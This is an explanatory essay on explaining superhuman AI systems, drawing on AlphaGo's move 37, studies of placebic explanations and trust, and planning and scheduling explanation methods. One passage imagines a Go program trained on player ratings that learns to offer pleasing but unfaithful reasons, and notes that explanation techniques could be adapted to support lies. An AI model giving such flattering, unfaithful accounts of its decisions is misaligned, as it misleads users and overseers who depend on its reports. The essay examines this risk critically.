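# Should superhuman AI systems be explained to the people who use them?

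## What does it mean to explain a system that outperforms people?

Some AI systems do particular tasks better than the best people. Most of them output only an answer, such as a move in a game, a delivery route or a plan for filling a lorry. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) work on adding explanations, which give a person information about why a system produced its output. People disagree about whether users need explanations from a system that already outperforms them, partly because "explanation" means different things to different people. A Go game from 2016 illustrates these differences.

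### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. In the second game, Lee, playing white, put a stone on Q11, four lines in from the right-hand edge, to claim the area behind it. AlphaGo answered with move 37 at P10, diagonally next to Lee's stone on the side facing the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit. So far from the edge, it seems to concede far too much, since White looks free to secure the whole right side.

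Michael Redmond, the professional commentating in English, at first suspected that someone had relayed the move wrongly, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay written between the second and third games. He thought P7 was "more normal". Lee left his chair with his clock running and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply. After losing, he called himself "quite speechless", according to KUCB's *Google A.I. Computer Takes Second Game From Human Champion* (2016). Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, says in Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* that no experienced human player would ever have played the move.

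Accounts differ on whether the move was good. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, however, expert commentary had Lee ahead for several stretches afterwards, and the move hurt him mainly by unsettling him and using up his time. Redmond, talking to the American Go E-Journal the next day, also thought the game stayed close for a while. *Stonefight* raises the question of who, other than AlphaGo, could settle the matter. By 2019 there was a second program to consult, and AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go engine, would have made one exchange first and then played the same point. That is decent evidence that the move was sound, but it doesn't help a person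 see why.

A move's strangeness didn't show whether it was good, either. In game four Lee played a move that Google rated as improbable as move 37, at 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo followed it with a mistake and lost. In game five AlphaGo made an early move that looked like an error, and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, left open whether it was a mistake or something new and effective. A person who had to decide immediately whether to trust AlphaGo's next odd-looking move would have had very little evidence to use.

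### Four answers to "why did it play that?"

Someone who asks why AlphaGo played P10 might want a justification of the move, a list of the inputs that influenced the choice, an account of what the program computed, or a description of how DeepMind trained and tested it, and an answer to one of these requests does not answer the others.

A justification defends a move by pointing to the position on the board. The stone at P10, for example, had influence towards the centre and the top. Lee never took the point that would have firmed up his right side, because he felt he had to defend above it, and in the closing phase AlphaGo forced him back two rows. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) justifies moves from other games in the same way. In one game, AlphaGo lined up six stones along the second line from the edge, which a Go saying associates with defeat. The paper justifies this by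 pointing out that the stones kept White's groups apart and let AlphaGo wear down White's influence from both ends. A faithful explanation has to name what caused the output. These justifications may not do that, even if they are good Go analysis, because nothing inside the program has to correspond to the thought "keep White's groups apart".

A list of influential inputs is closer to how the system works. AlphaGo's inputs are positions on the board, so the list for move 37 would pick out the stones whose removal would have changed the choice. Such lists are most useful when a system has gone wrong. *Scope and Sense of Explainability for AI-Systems* (Leventi-Peetz, Östreich and colleagues, 2021) recalls the well-known image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the picture. Anyone who sees the snow highlighted understands the mistake at once. The list helps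 less with a good but baffling move. If it highlighted Q11 and the black stones in the lower right, a Go player would learn which parts of the board influenced AlphaGo's choice, but not why they favour P10 over P7.

Explaining the move in terms of internal computation requires knowing roughly how AlphaGo picks moves. It uses neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose weights a computer adjusts during training. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes a "policy network" that selects moves and a "value network" that predicts the winner, and AlphaGo combines both with a search through possible continuations. After the game, one of the programmers examined the files. According to Redmond, AlphaGo had given the move a probability of about one in ten thousand, which put it at the very edge of the search, and then moved it to the top after analyzing the continuations. (Google gives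 the same figure as the chance of a human playing the move.) Redmond added, "I still don't really understand the mechanics of it".

A blog post, *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, tries to explain why AlphaGo played the move. Because the move started with such a low probability, it must have had a very high estimated value to be chosen. Part of that estimate came from fast simulated games in which AlphaGo imitated human play. These were unlikely to favour a move so unlike human play, so the high value must have come from the value network, which had learned from AlphaGo's games against itself. This is a plausible inference from AlphaGo's design, not a record of what happened. It also doesn't explain why the value network rated P10 so highly, because that rating depends on millions of connections within the network.

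A description of training and testing is the easiest explanation to give. Google's *AlphaGo* reports that DeepMind trained the networks on 30 million moves from expert games until they predicted the human move 57 percent of the time, against a previous record of 44 percent. AlphaGo then played thousands of games against itself and improved by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, before it played Fan and Lee. This description gives a reason to expect that AlphaGo's moves are mostly good, but the reason is only as strong as the tests and doesn't concern P10 in particular. Chris Maddison, who contributed to AlphaGo, told the University of Toronto that one can count a program's wins against other programs, but it is hard to know whether such measures are accurate until the program plays a human.

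### Superhuman at what?

A superhuman system is one that reliably outperforms the best people at a stated task by a stated measure. The choice of measure affects how people judge the system's decisions. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would take a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty. Commentators who were counting points saw slack moves, but the moves were fine for winning games. A record of five games with one loss is also weak evidence that a system is reliably better than people.

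By late 2026, AI systems have long outperformed people at chess and Go, but the comparison is less clear in mathematics and planning. Hassabis recounts how AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, surpassed the top human chess players and then the best specialised chess programs. In mathematics, a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, so it matched very strong teenagers. In 2026 OpenAI announced that a system of 10,000 AI agents had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that disputes about the discovery remain. If the proof stands, the agents solved a problem that no person had managed to solve, but this doesn't show that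 they are reliably better than people across mathematics. Planning is harder to assess because tasks such as loading lorries have no recognised world champion. Systems are usually compared on cost, distance or time with whoever did the job before, who may not have been the best person at it.

### Why these systems are opaque

Philosophers discussed opacity in computer simulations before they turned to machine learning. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* uses Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition: a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of the process that affect what we can learn from it. A program can therefore be more opaque to Lee than to its programmers, and it can become less opaque over time. Humphreys called a process "essentially opaque" to a person who cannot know all these elements. Boge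 and Paul Grünke added a stronger category, "fundamentally opaque", for a process whose elements no one can fully know.

One reason a person may not know the relevant steps in a process is that there are too many to follow, even if each step is trivial. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that this is true of Humphreys's simulations.

The other reason, unrelated to length, is what Humphreys calls representational opacity. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains this to mean that nobody can tell how the model represents the thing it is about. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) points out that a neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since one can write down the whole expression, but the parts of that expression do not stand for anything a person recognises in the subject. *The Representational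 Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) adds that one cannot identify the high-level rules a network has learned, and so cannot tell how, or whether, its weights carry them out.

AlphaGo's search and its value network are hard to explain for different reasons. The search consists of ordinary Go moves, and a patient player could follow any single line of it, but there are too many lines to follow them all. With the value network, a Go professional could slow down the computation and print out every weight, and would still find nothing that looks like a reason.

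An opaque system is one whose operations a person can inspect but cannot follow as reasons for an output. Secrecy is a separate problem. If a company will not let anyone look at its model, the remedy is access, which solves neither of Humphreys's problems. Papers also differ on whether training is opaque. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) holds that the procedure is transparent and only the trained network is opaque; students in a first machine-learning course often have to write the central algorithm themselves. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) finds a separate "learning opacity" in how training arrives at a particular network. These claims are compatible, because a person can know the training procedure and still be unable to say why it produced a network that favors P10.

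### Who is asking, and what for

The user of a system is the person who acts on its output. Taken literally, that means the user in Seoul was Aja Huang, the DeepMind team member who sat across from Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones. He needed no explanation to put a stone on P10. The developers did need one, especially after the loss in game four, when they had a fault to find. Lee was the affected person, though he had volunteered, which the affected person in most applications has not. Someone whom a bank's system turns down for a loan is neither its user (the loan officer) nor its developer, and probably cares less about the network's weights than about whether the refusal was correct and how to challenge it. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) illustrate how explanations depend on the audience with a physician who explains a diagnosis one way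 to the patient and another, perhaps more technical, way to her colleagues.

People who call for explanations also tend to confuse two claims. The first is that explanations are useful because people who get them will decide better or learn something, which an experiment could disprove. The second is that explanations are necessary, so nobody should rely on the system without them. Either claim can be true without the other. Professionals learned a good deal from studying AlphaGo's moves afterwards, but AlphaGo won without anyone at the board understanding them. A bank, in turn, might owe a rejected applicant its reasons even if hearing them improves no decision.

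People can make a strong system worse in two ways, which are also easily confused. One is human feedback, meaning the human judgements or examples that go into training. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee began by imitating human players, and an estimate of human habits nearly ruled out move 37, so Fan Hui is not quite right to credit its style to freedom from the tradition and teaching of human play. (A later version, AlphaGo Zero, did not use human games.) The other is an override, where a user replaces the system's output while it is running. If Huang had been free to choose and had put the stone on Redmond's P7, that would have been an override. It would have changed one game, whereas a bad habit from training affects every game the system plays. Evidence that one of these does harm is therefore not evidence about the other.

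Many researchers hold that users need explanations to catch a system's mistakes. Sceptics reply that explanations mostly satisfy an expectation and do not improve decisions. Sreedharan and colleagues want systems to model what the user expects and either act accordingly or explain why they didn't. Leventi-Peetz and colleagues use move 37 to argue that discarding solutions because nobody thoroughly understands them would waste much of what these systems can do. Others would judge a system by its measured results alone or, where the task allows it, by a certificate. A certificate is evidence that lets a simple procedure check an answer, such as a machine-checked proof. Some philosophers hold that whoever makes a decision owes reasons to the people it affects, however good the results are.

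## Why do people want explanations, even ones they cannot follow?

People expect explanations from one another, so they will probably expect them from machines too. Sreedharan and colleagues begin their case for explainable systems by describing when people ask each other for reasons, which is mainly when someone's behaviour surprises them. People have a rough idea of what someone else can do and wants to do, and they ask for an explanation when the other person's behaviour doesn't fit it. Even correct behaviour can be surprising. A toddler who played the best move on a chessboard would baffle any onlooker, much as move 37 baffled Redmond. People also offer explanations to teach, either to show that a decision wasn't a fluke or to find out where the listener's understanding differs from their own.

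On this account, familiarity and trust can both reduce the demand for explanations. Long-standing colleagues know what to expect of each other and can work together almost without talking. People also ask fewer questions of someone they trust, even when a decision makes no sense to them. With a superhuman system, familiarity has a more limited effect. A dispatcher who has used a route planner for a year will know which routes it usually picks, but if the planner is better at the job than he is, some of its routes will still surprise him. His trust can still grow if the results are good. So demand should be strongest when a system is new and should fall as it builds a good record, even if its users never understand it any better.

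Research on teamwork offers a related argument. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the American military research agency DARPA, adopts a set of rules for machines that work in teams with people. Teammates have to be able to predict each other, so such a machine must make itself observable and understandable. This is a reasonable requirement for a robot helping someone carry a table, but it is harder to impose on a Go program whose best moves no player would have predicted.

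Sreedharan and colleagues also report opposing arguments. One is that Facebook's systems make millions of recommendations without users asking for reasons. Another is that AI systems may become more intelligent than any human, and that making them explain their "obviously correct" decisions would needlessly limit them. The Facebook example is weak because very little depends on which post comes next in a feed. The second argument depends on the decisions being correct, but whether a particular decision is correct is what a user most needs to find out. AlphaGo won its five-game match against Lee but lost the fourth game because of its own mistake.

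Sreedharan and colleagues give four reasons for wanting explanations anyway:

- People explain themselves to each other, so a natural interaction with an AI system requires explanations too.
- People need to be able to contest high-stakes decisions if they are to see them as fair.
- A system only has an estimate of what people want, and a conversation about its reasons lets them correct that estimate.
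- Systems fail in ways that nobody anticipated, and explanations help people notice. Facebook asked some users who had watched a video of a Black man whether they wanted to see more videos of primates. The prompt was appalling, but it did expose the fault, which a silent change to people's feeds would have hidden.

Only the argument from expectation would still hold if the explanations were empty or false. People cannot use a reason unrelated to the output to contest a decision, correct a goal or find a fault. An empty reason might still make the interaction feel natural, and psychologists have studied how little information people will accept.

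### Reasons that carry no information

The best-known experiment is reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 adults at a library photocopier at the City University of New York, just before they paid for their copies, and asked to go first with either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which has the form of a reason but adds no information, since everyone at a photocopier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information. It should do no better than the bare request if people listened to the content, but as well as the real reason if they responded to the form.

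When the favour was small, because the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60 percent agreed to the bare request, 93 percent agreed when given a placebic reason (one that added no information), and 94 percent agreed when given a real one. When the favour was large, the figures were 24, 24 and 42 percent. The placebic reason therefore raised agreement only when the favour was small. Most decisions for which people propose explaining an AI system are more like the large favour.

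The evidence is weak even for small favours. Those groups had only 15 or 16 people each, and one of the two experimenters knew the hypothesis. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the results for small and large favours and got compliance rates of 37.5 percent for no reason, 50 percent for the placebic reason and 62.5 percent for the real one. The 12.5-point gap between no reason and the placebic reason has a standard error of 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap for small favours alone is statistically significant, but it is one of many comparisons the researchers could have made, and in groups this small only a very large gap can reach significance.

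*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1984), a partial replication of the photocopier study, did not reproduce the original result. People complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people "are sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is a much weaker claim than the popular version of their study, in which any "because" is enough to get people to comply.

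*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on users of an app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned a day's meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanation, and ten got a placebic one, in which the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The last ten read that the algorithm would use these details to work out figures such as her minimum calorie intake, and they also saw how certain the system was.

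Only two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine in the placebic group and all ten in the group with fuller explanations. Eight people in the placebic group felt they understood how the app processed the data, compared with six in the group that read about the calculation. Nobody without an explanation picked the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did.

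Groups of ten are too small to settle much, and one of the placebic sentences was less empty than Langer's. It included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people in that group who picked the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the "since" did. The fuller explanations were also fictional, because Eiband and colleagues had built only a mock-up with prepared meals, not an algorithm. Most of the people who read an explanation trusted the app, even though none of the explanations was faithful.

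Bad explanations can also make people less inclined to trust or follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, with help from an AI's predictions. Some got "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached its prediction, and fewer of these people followed the AI. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found in an experiment that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, whatever accuracy they had seen. This is a particular problem for superhuman systems, because a faithful account of why AlphaGo chose P10 might make very little sense to a human and could lower a player's trust in a good move.

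### The feeling of having understood

People are also poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil used the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they can explain how a thing works in more detail than they really can. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants in their study rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. The ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

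Part of the illusion may come from confusing how to use a thing with how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair a phone with it, not how short-range radio works. Knowing the names of things can have a similar effect. A Go player who can call move 37 a shoulder hit may feel that this explains something. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will increase as information becomes easier to get, because people tend to think they know what they can easily look up or get from an AI.

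*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for the illusion in people who had read an AI system's explanations. Participants played private lenders on an imaginary lending platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default. The model combined 100 decision trees, too many for a person to follow together. A table showed how much each fact about a borrower had raised or lowered the predicted risk from a starting point of 32 percent, the share of loans in the data that had defaulted. For instance, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Researchers call these numbers Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players who produced it.

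In the online version, 107 people rated their understanding of the model at 4.33 out of 7 on average before they saw explanations, and at 4.75 afterwards. They then answered eight questions about what the model would predict for particular borrowers, and got 2.66 right on average, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. After they saw their scores, their average rating dropped to 3.64. Another 40 people took part under a moderator's supervision and spent longer on the explanations. They got 2.85 questions right on average, and their ratings fell from 4.60 to 3.73.

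In the study by Chromik and colleagues, people who said they understood the model mostly couldn't predict it. Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking users how well they understood, and these results suggest that users' answers are a poor measure of understanding. The study tested no one without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations taught people anything. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews related work on chatbots, including an experiment in which longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

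### Would people give up accuracy for an explanation?

People say they want explanations when researchers ask about explanations alone. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 170 people rated how important it was, for each of twenty uses of AI, that the system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5. Reviewing parole scored 5 and organising pictures scored 2, and ratings showed no clear difference between AI that decided and AI that only advised. In another study, 261 people rated systems with accuracies from 60 to 90 percent, and they cared only slightly less about explanations from the more accurate ones. That counts a little against the idea that trust reduces the demand for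 explanations, although reading an accuracy figure is not the same as seeing a year of good results.

People answered differently when they had to trade explanations against accuracy. Two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, used a slider that ran from a completely accurate but unexplainable AI to a completely explainable but inaccurate one. On average, people chose the accurate side. They preferred accuracy more strongly when the stakes were high, which is also when they had most wanted explanations, though the effect of stakes was tiny in the larger study. The slider may have exaggerated the preference for accuracy, because a completely accurate system has no mistakes for an explanation to reveal. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

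Citizens' juries give ordinary people time to hear evidence and argue before they choose. In 2019, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, held two of them, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population, who spent five days on the question. They compared three systems in four situations. System A explained itself fully but was less accurate than human experts. System B matched the experts and gave a partial explanation. System C beat the experts and gave no explanation, which is the choice that a superhuman opaque system presents. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

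| Situation | A: full explanation, below experts | B: partial explanation, equal to experts | C: no explanation, better than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors mostly asked for explanations when someone could act on them. In the medical cases, they thought about the lives that accuracy would save and the kidneys that a poor match would waste. One compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out. A few, though, thought an explanation could help stroke patients reduce their risk of another stroke. For recruitment, jurors doubted that there was a single best candidate, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to do better next time. For criminal justice, they worried about biased data and thought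 an explanation might help an offender change.

The witnesses may have affected the votes. The medical sessions heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, while the other sessions heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use such systems and not be subject to them. Van der Veer and colleagues also mention an earlier survey in which 88 percent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, though they were not asked to give up accuracy for it. Unlike their patients, physicians would use a diagnostic system and may have to answer for its mistakes, which gives them their own reason to want explanations.

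More recent surveys also disagree. According to NatCen, a British social research organisation, the British public put explainability ahead of accuracy when they had to choose. 61 percent said they would be more comfortable with AI if they had information about how decisions are made, and 65 percent said they would be if they could appeal to a human. Global Government Forum's *License to build* reports that the British public prefer explainability in public-sector AI too. However, Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that accuracy outweighed every other attribute in a survey of American patients. Some of this disagreement looks like the juries' division between medicine and everything else, but that can't explain all of it, because the public-sector research also covered cancer prediction. The answers probably also depend a good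 deal on how the question describes the trade-off.

The people in these surveys had nothing to lose by asking for an explanation. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants did have something to lose. They acted as lenders and could see an AI's predictions of who would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. The avoidance faded when the explanations were purely financial or the demographic details were hidden, so Chan attributes it to wilful ignorance. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations that would have improved their decisions. How much people want an explanation is therefore a poor guide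 to how much it would help them.

### The Alibaba warehouse

People sometimes accept a system's decisions more readily than a person's, even without an explanation. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day warehouse trial with the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Workers called pickers collect goods from the warehouse shelves, following a list of about 20 items. Fifty pickers took part, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. Half received their lists from a manager who seemed to have some control over the workload. The other half scanned a bar code and received lists from a machine that seemed to use an algorithm. The same rule actually assigned the lists in both groups.

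The pickers who got their lists from the machine rated the process about one standard deviation fairer and worked 15.6 to 17.9 percent more efficiently. The gains were largest among workers who said they were sensitive to fairness. A second trial with different workers gave similar results.

This is some evidence that people can work well with a system whose reasons they don't know. It is more limited evidence about explanations, because Bai and colleagues did not compare the algorithm with one that explained itself. Neither group got its lists in the warehouse's usual way, which was to take a printed one from a pile on a table, so the manager may have slowed one group down as much as the machine sped the other up. The machine's lists were also no fairer than the manager's, since both followed the same rule. Telling people that an algorithm assigned their work is close to the wording of the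 placebic explanations in the nutrition app, and it seems to have reassured them in much the same way.

### Should a system give people the explanations they like?

An expectation can still be a good reason to explain. Nussberger and colleagues describe a study in which people avoided a system that recommended jokes because it seemed opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. If users reject good advice until they hear a reason, giving them one could improve their results. But an empty reason might work just as well, and it would also make them more willing to follow the system when it is wrong.

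Sreedharan and colleagues separate an explanation's soundness from how well it satisfies the user. A sound explanation gives the real reason for a decision, so the decision should change if that reason no longer holds. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant has no collateral, it should reverse the refusal when she provides some. A misleading explanation can satisfy people just as well if it is what they want to hear. They therefore warn developers against training a system to learn which explanations make users happy. They imagine a language model such as GPT-3 generating plausible reasons to satisfy European regulations.

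Suppose a developer trained a Go program to explain its moves and judged the explanations by players' ratings. If players rated empty reasons about as highly as informative ones, as people did in the nutrition app, the training would not make the explanations informative. If players also marked down reasons that were faithful but strange, the program would score higher by quoting a familiar Go proverb that played no part in its choice. Without anyone intending to deceive them, players would feel that they understood the program but would be no better at telling a move like move 37 from the kind of mistake that lost AlphaGo its fourth game.

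## How can a superhuman system explain itself, and what does that cost?

Developers can derive a system's explanations from whatever produced its output, instead of training it on what users like to hear. For example, a route planner has a list of roads and travel times, which a program can compare with what the user believes. A scheduler can solve its problem again with the user's preferred alternative built in. Some AI systems produce a short program that people can read before they run it, and language models can write out their reasoning on the way to an answer. Each of these methods uses computing time, takes up the reader's attention or makes the results worse.

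### Correcting what the user believes

A good plan can look bad to a user who has a fact wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that planning programs explained their plans only in terms of their own model of the task, and called this a "soliloquy". In their alternative, model reconciliation, the program also uses an estimate of the user's model and searches for the fewest corrections to it that would make the plan the best one in that model too.

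Suppose a planner sends a van to a customer by the ring road, while the dispatcher would have sent it over the bridge. Their travel times, in minutes, are:

| Route | Dispatcher's model | Planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 20 | closed |
| Town centre | 28 | 43 |
| Ring road | 35 | 35 |
| Harbour road | 38 | 38 |

The dispatcher doesn't know that the bridge is closed, that roadworks add 15 minutes in the town centre, that a new speed limit adds 5 minutes to the ring road, or that a new slip road takes 5 minutes off it. The program starts from the dispatcher's model, corrects one fact at a time and works out the best route after each correction. No single correction makes the ring road the best route. With the bridge closed, the dispatcher would choose the town centre at 28 minutes, and with any other correction he would still choose the bridge. The program then tries the six possible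 pairs. Only the bridge closure and the roadworks together make the ring road the best route, so the program gives those two facts as the explanation. It omits the speed limit and the slip road because they cancel out.

If π is the plan, M is the user's model and E is a set of corrections, the program looks for the smallest E for which C(π, M + E) = C\*(M + E), where C is the plan's cost in the corrected model and C\* is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. Every correction has to be true in the planner's model, so the program can't justify its route by citing a flood that isn't in that model. Sreedharan and colleagues point out, however, that developers can adapt the same techniques to support lies.

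The shortest explanation can also stop being convincing when the user learns more. If the dispatcher hears about the speed limit but not the slip road, he will think the ring road takes 40 minutes and prefer the harbour road at 38. Mentioning the slip road at the start would prevent this. Sreedharan and colleagues call an explanation "monotonic" if nothing else the user learns about the planner's model can make the plan look wrong. In this example, the shortest monotonic explanation has three facts instead of two.

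The computation needed for the search grows quickly. Four differences between the models give 16 possible sets of corrections, but 20 differences give more than a million, and the program has to solve the planning problem again for each set it tries. Faster tests skip some of this work, but they don't guarantee that the plan is the best one in the corrected model. The planner also has to estimate what the user believes. If it is unclear whether the dispatcher knows about the bridge, the system can ask him or mention it anyway, which makes the explanation longer. Choosing the shortest explanation may still leave several options, which users don't find equally valuable, according to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020).

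Sreedharan and colleagues report a study in which people judged a simulated robot's route through a building and could ask for facts missing from their floor map. Most correctly identified whether the route was valid and whether it was the best. In another study, people had to explain a plan while revealing as little as possible, and most gave the same minimal explanations the program would have found.

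In these tasks, a person with the right map could find the best route. Model reconciliation assumes that users reason perfectly once they have the facts, which is least realistic when the system is superhuman. A dispatcher with 200 deliveries could know every travel time in the city and still be unable to tell whether a plan was good. Lee knew the rules of Go and could see every stone on the board, so model reconciliation would have had nothing to correct when AlphaGo played P10.

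### Answering "why not?"

A user who can't evaluate a whole plan may still have a particular alternative in mind. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation "contrastive" if it answers why the system did not reach a different outcome, or what would happen if the information were different. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The system then solves the problem again and compares the results.

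Suppose a workshop has one machine and three jobs. Job A takes one hour, B takes two and C takes three. Until each job is finished, the workshop loses £30 an hour on A, £40 on B and £30 on C. The scheduler puts them in the order A, B, C, so they finish after one, three and six hours and cost £30 + £120 + £180 = £330. The manager asks why C doesn't go first. If C goes first, the best order is C, A, B, which costs £90 + £120 + £240 = £450, or £120 more. The scheduler has to reorder the other jobs to make a fair comparison, because simply swapping A and C would cost £470 and make her idea look worse than it is.

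Now suppose that a customer will collect job A after two hours. Putting C first is then impossible, so the scheduler can't report how much worse that schedule would be. Instead, it can look for a minimal set of constraints that conflict. It removes one constraint at a time and checks whether the alternative is still impossible. If it is, the scheduler leaves that constraint out of the explanation. This removes everything about job B and leaves the request to put C first, C's three hours, the rule that the machine does one job at a time, and A's deadline. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) also describes how to find a set of constraints that, if relaxed, would make a solution possible again.

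A manager can compare these constraints with what she knows. If A's customer has phoned to say that tomorrow is fine, she has found a mistake in the scheduler's data, even though she couldn't have produced a better schedule herself. NASA has a tool of this kind, Crosscheck, for its Perseverance rover on Mars. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) explain in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that when a scheduler puts an activity in an invalid place, users can usually work out which constraint is missing by looking at the schedule. When it leaves an activity out, the cause is harder to find, and Crosscheck helps users find it.

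An explanation can sometimes be shorter than the full comparison behind it. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) gives an example in which people rate possible meeting times, with lower numbers being better, and the ratings for the system's schedule add up to 10. A user asks about moving one meeting to noon, which she rated 4 and Bob rated 7. Those two ratings already add up to 11, so the alternative is worse whatever the other ratings are.

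*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to university degree plans. One example asks why Programming Fundamentals can't wait until semester 4, which is in spring. The two courses that build on it run only in spring, so the student couldn't take them until semester 6. At least one of them has to come before a compulsory course that runs only in autumn, and by then the degree has no autumn semester left. Lera-Leri and colleagues use a solver to extract the conflicting constraints, arrange them in a graph that shows how they are connected, and have the language model GPT-4o turn the graph into prose.

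They then asked why the course wasn't in semester 3. The solver found no conflict, and semester 3 would have been just as good. When they gave GPT-4o the plan and the course data without the solver's analysis, it wrongly answered that semester 3 would violate the timing of prerequisites, and a student would have had no reason to doubt this.

Even with the solver's analysis, the explanations mentioned only 84 percent of the relevant constraints on average, though this was better than the 64 percent when GPT-4o received the constraints as a plain list. The explanations were also hard to read. They scored about 21 on an index that estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs, which is more than most undergraduates choosing courses have.

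In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) compared explanations from a solver with explanations that a separate program worked out afterwards from the finished schedule. His test case had three satellites, ten requests for images and a single ground station in the Arctic. Two of the satellites never passed over the station, so they couldn't send pictures down. The third could, but it had only 1.6 gigabytes of free storage and each picture needed 1.8. Seven requests were impossible. For two of them, the separate program listed missing ground contact as a cause along with the lack of storage, although the lack of storage alone ruled them out. An operator who believed this might have paid for an unnecessary ground contact.

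For three other requests, either more storage or a new ground contact would have solved the problem, but the separate program mentioned only the missing contact. An operator would not have learned that freeing up 0.2 gigabytes would also have worked. Khan, who works for a company in this field, built the case to bring out such failures, so we can't infer much about ordinary schedules from the error rates. Khan also did not test the explanations on operators. But the case does show that a plausible explanation can be wrong even when every fact in it is true.

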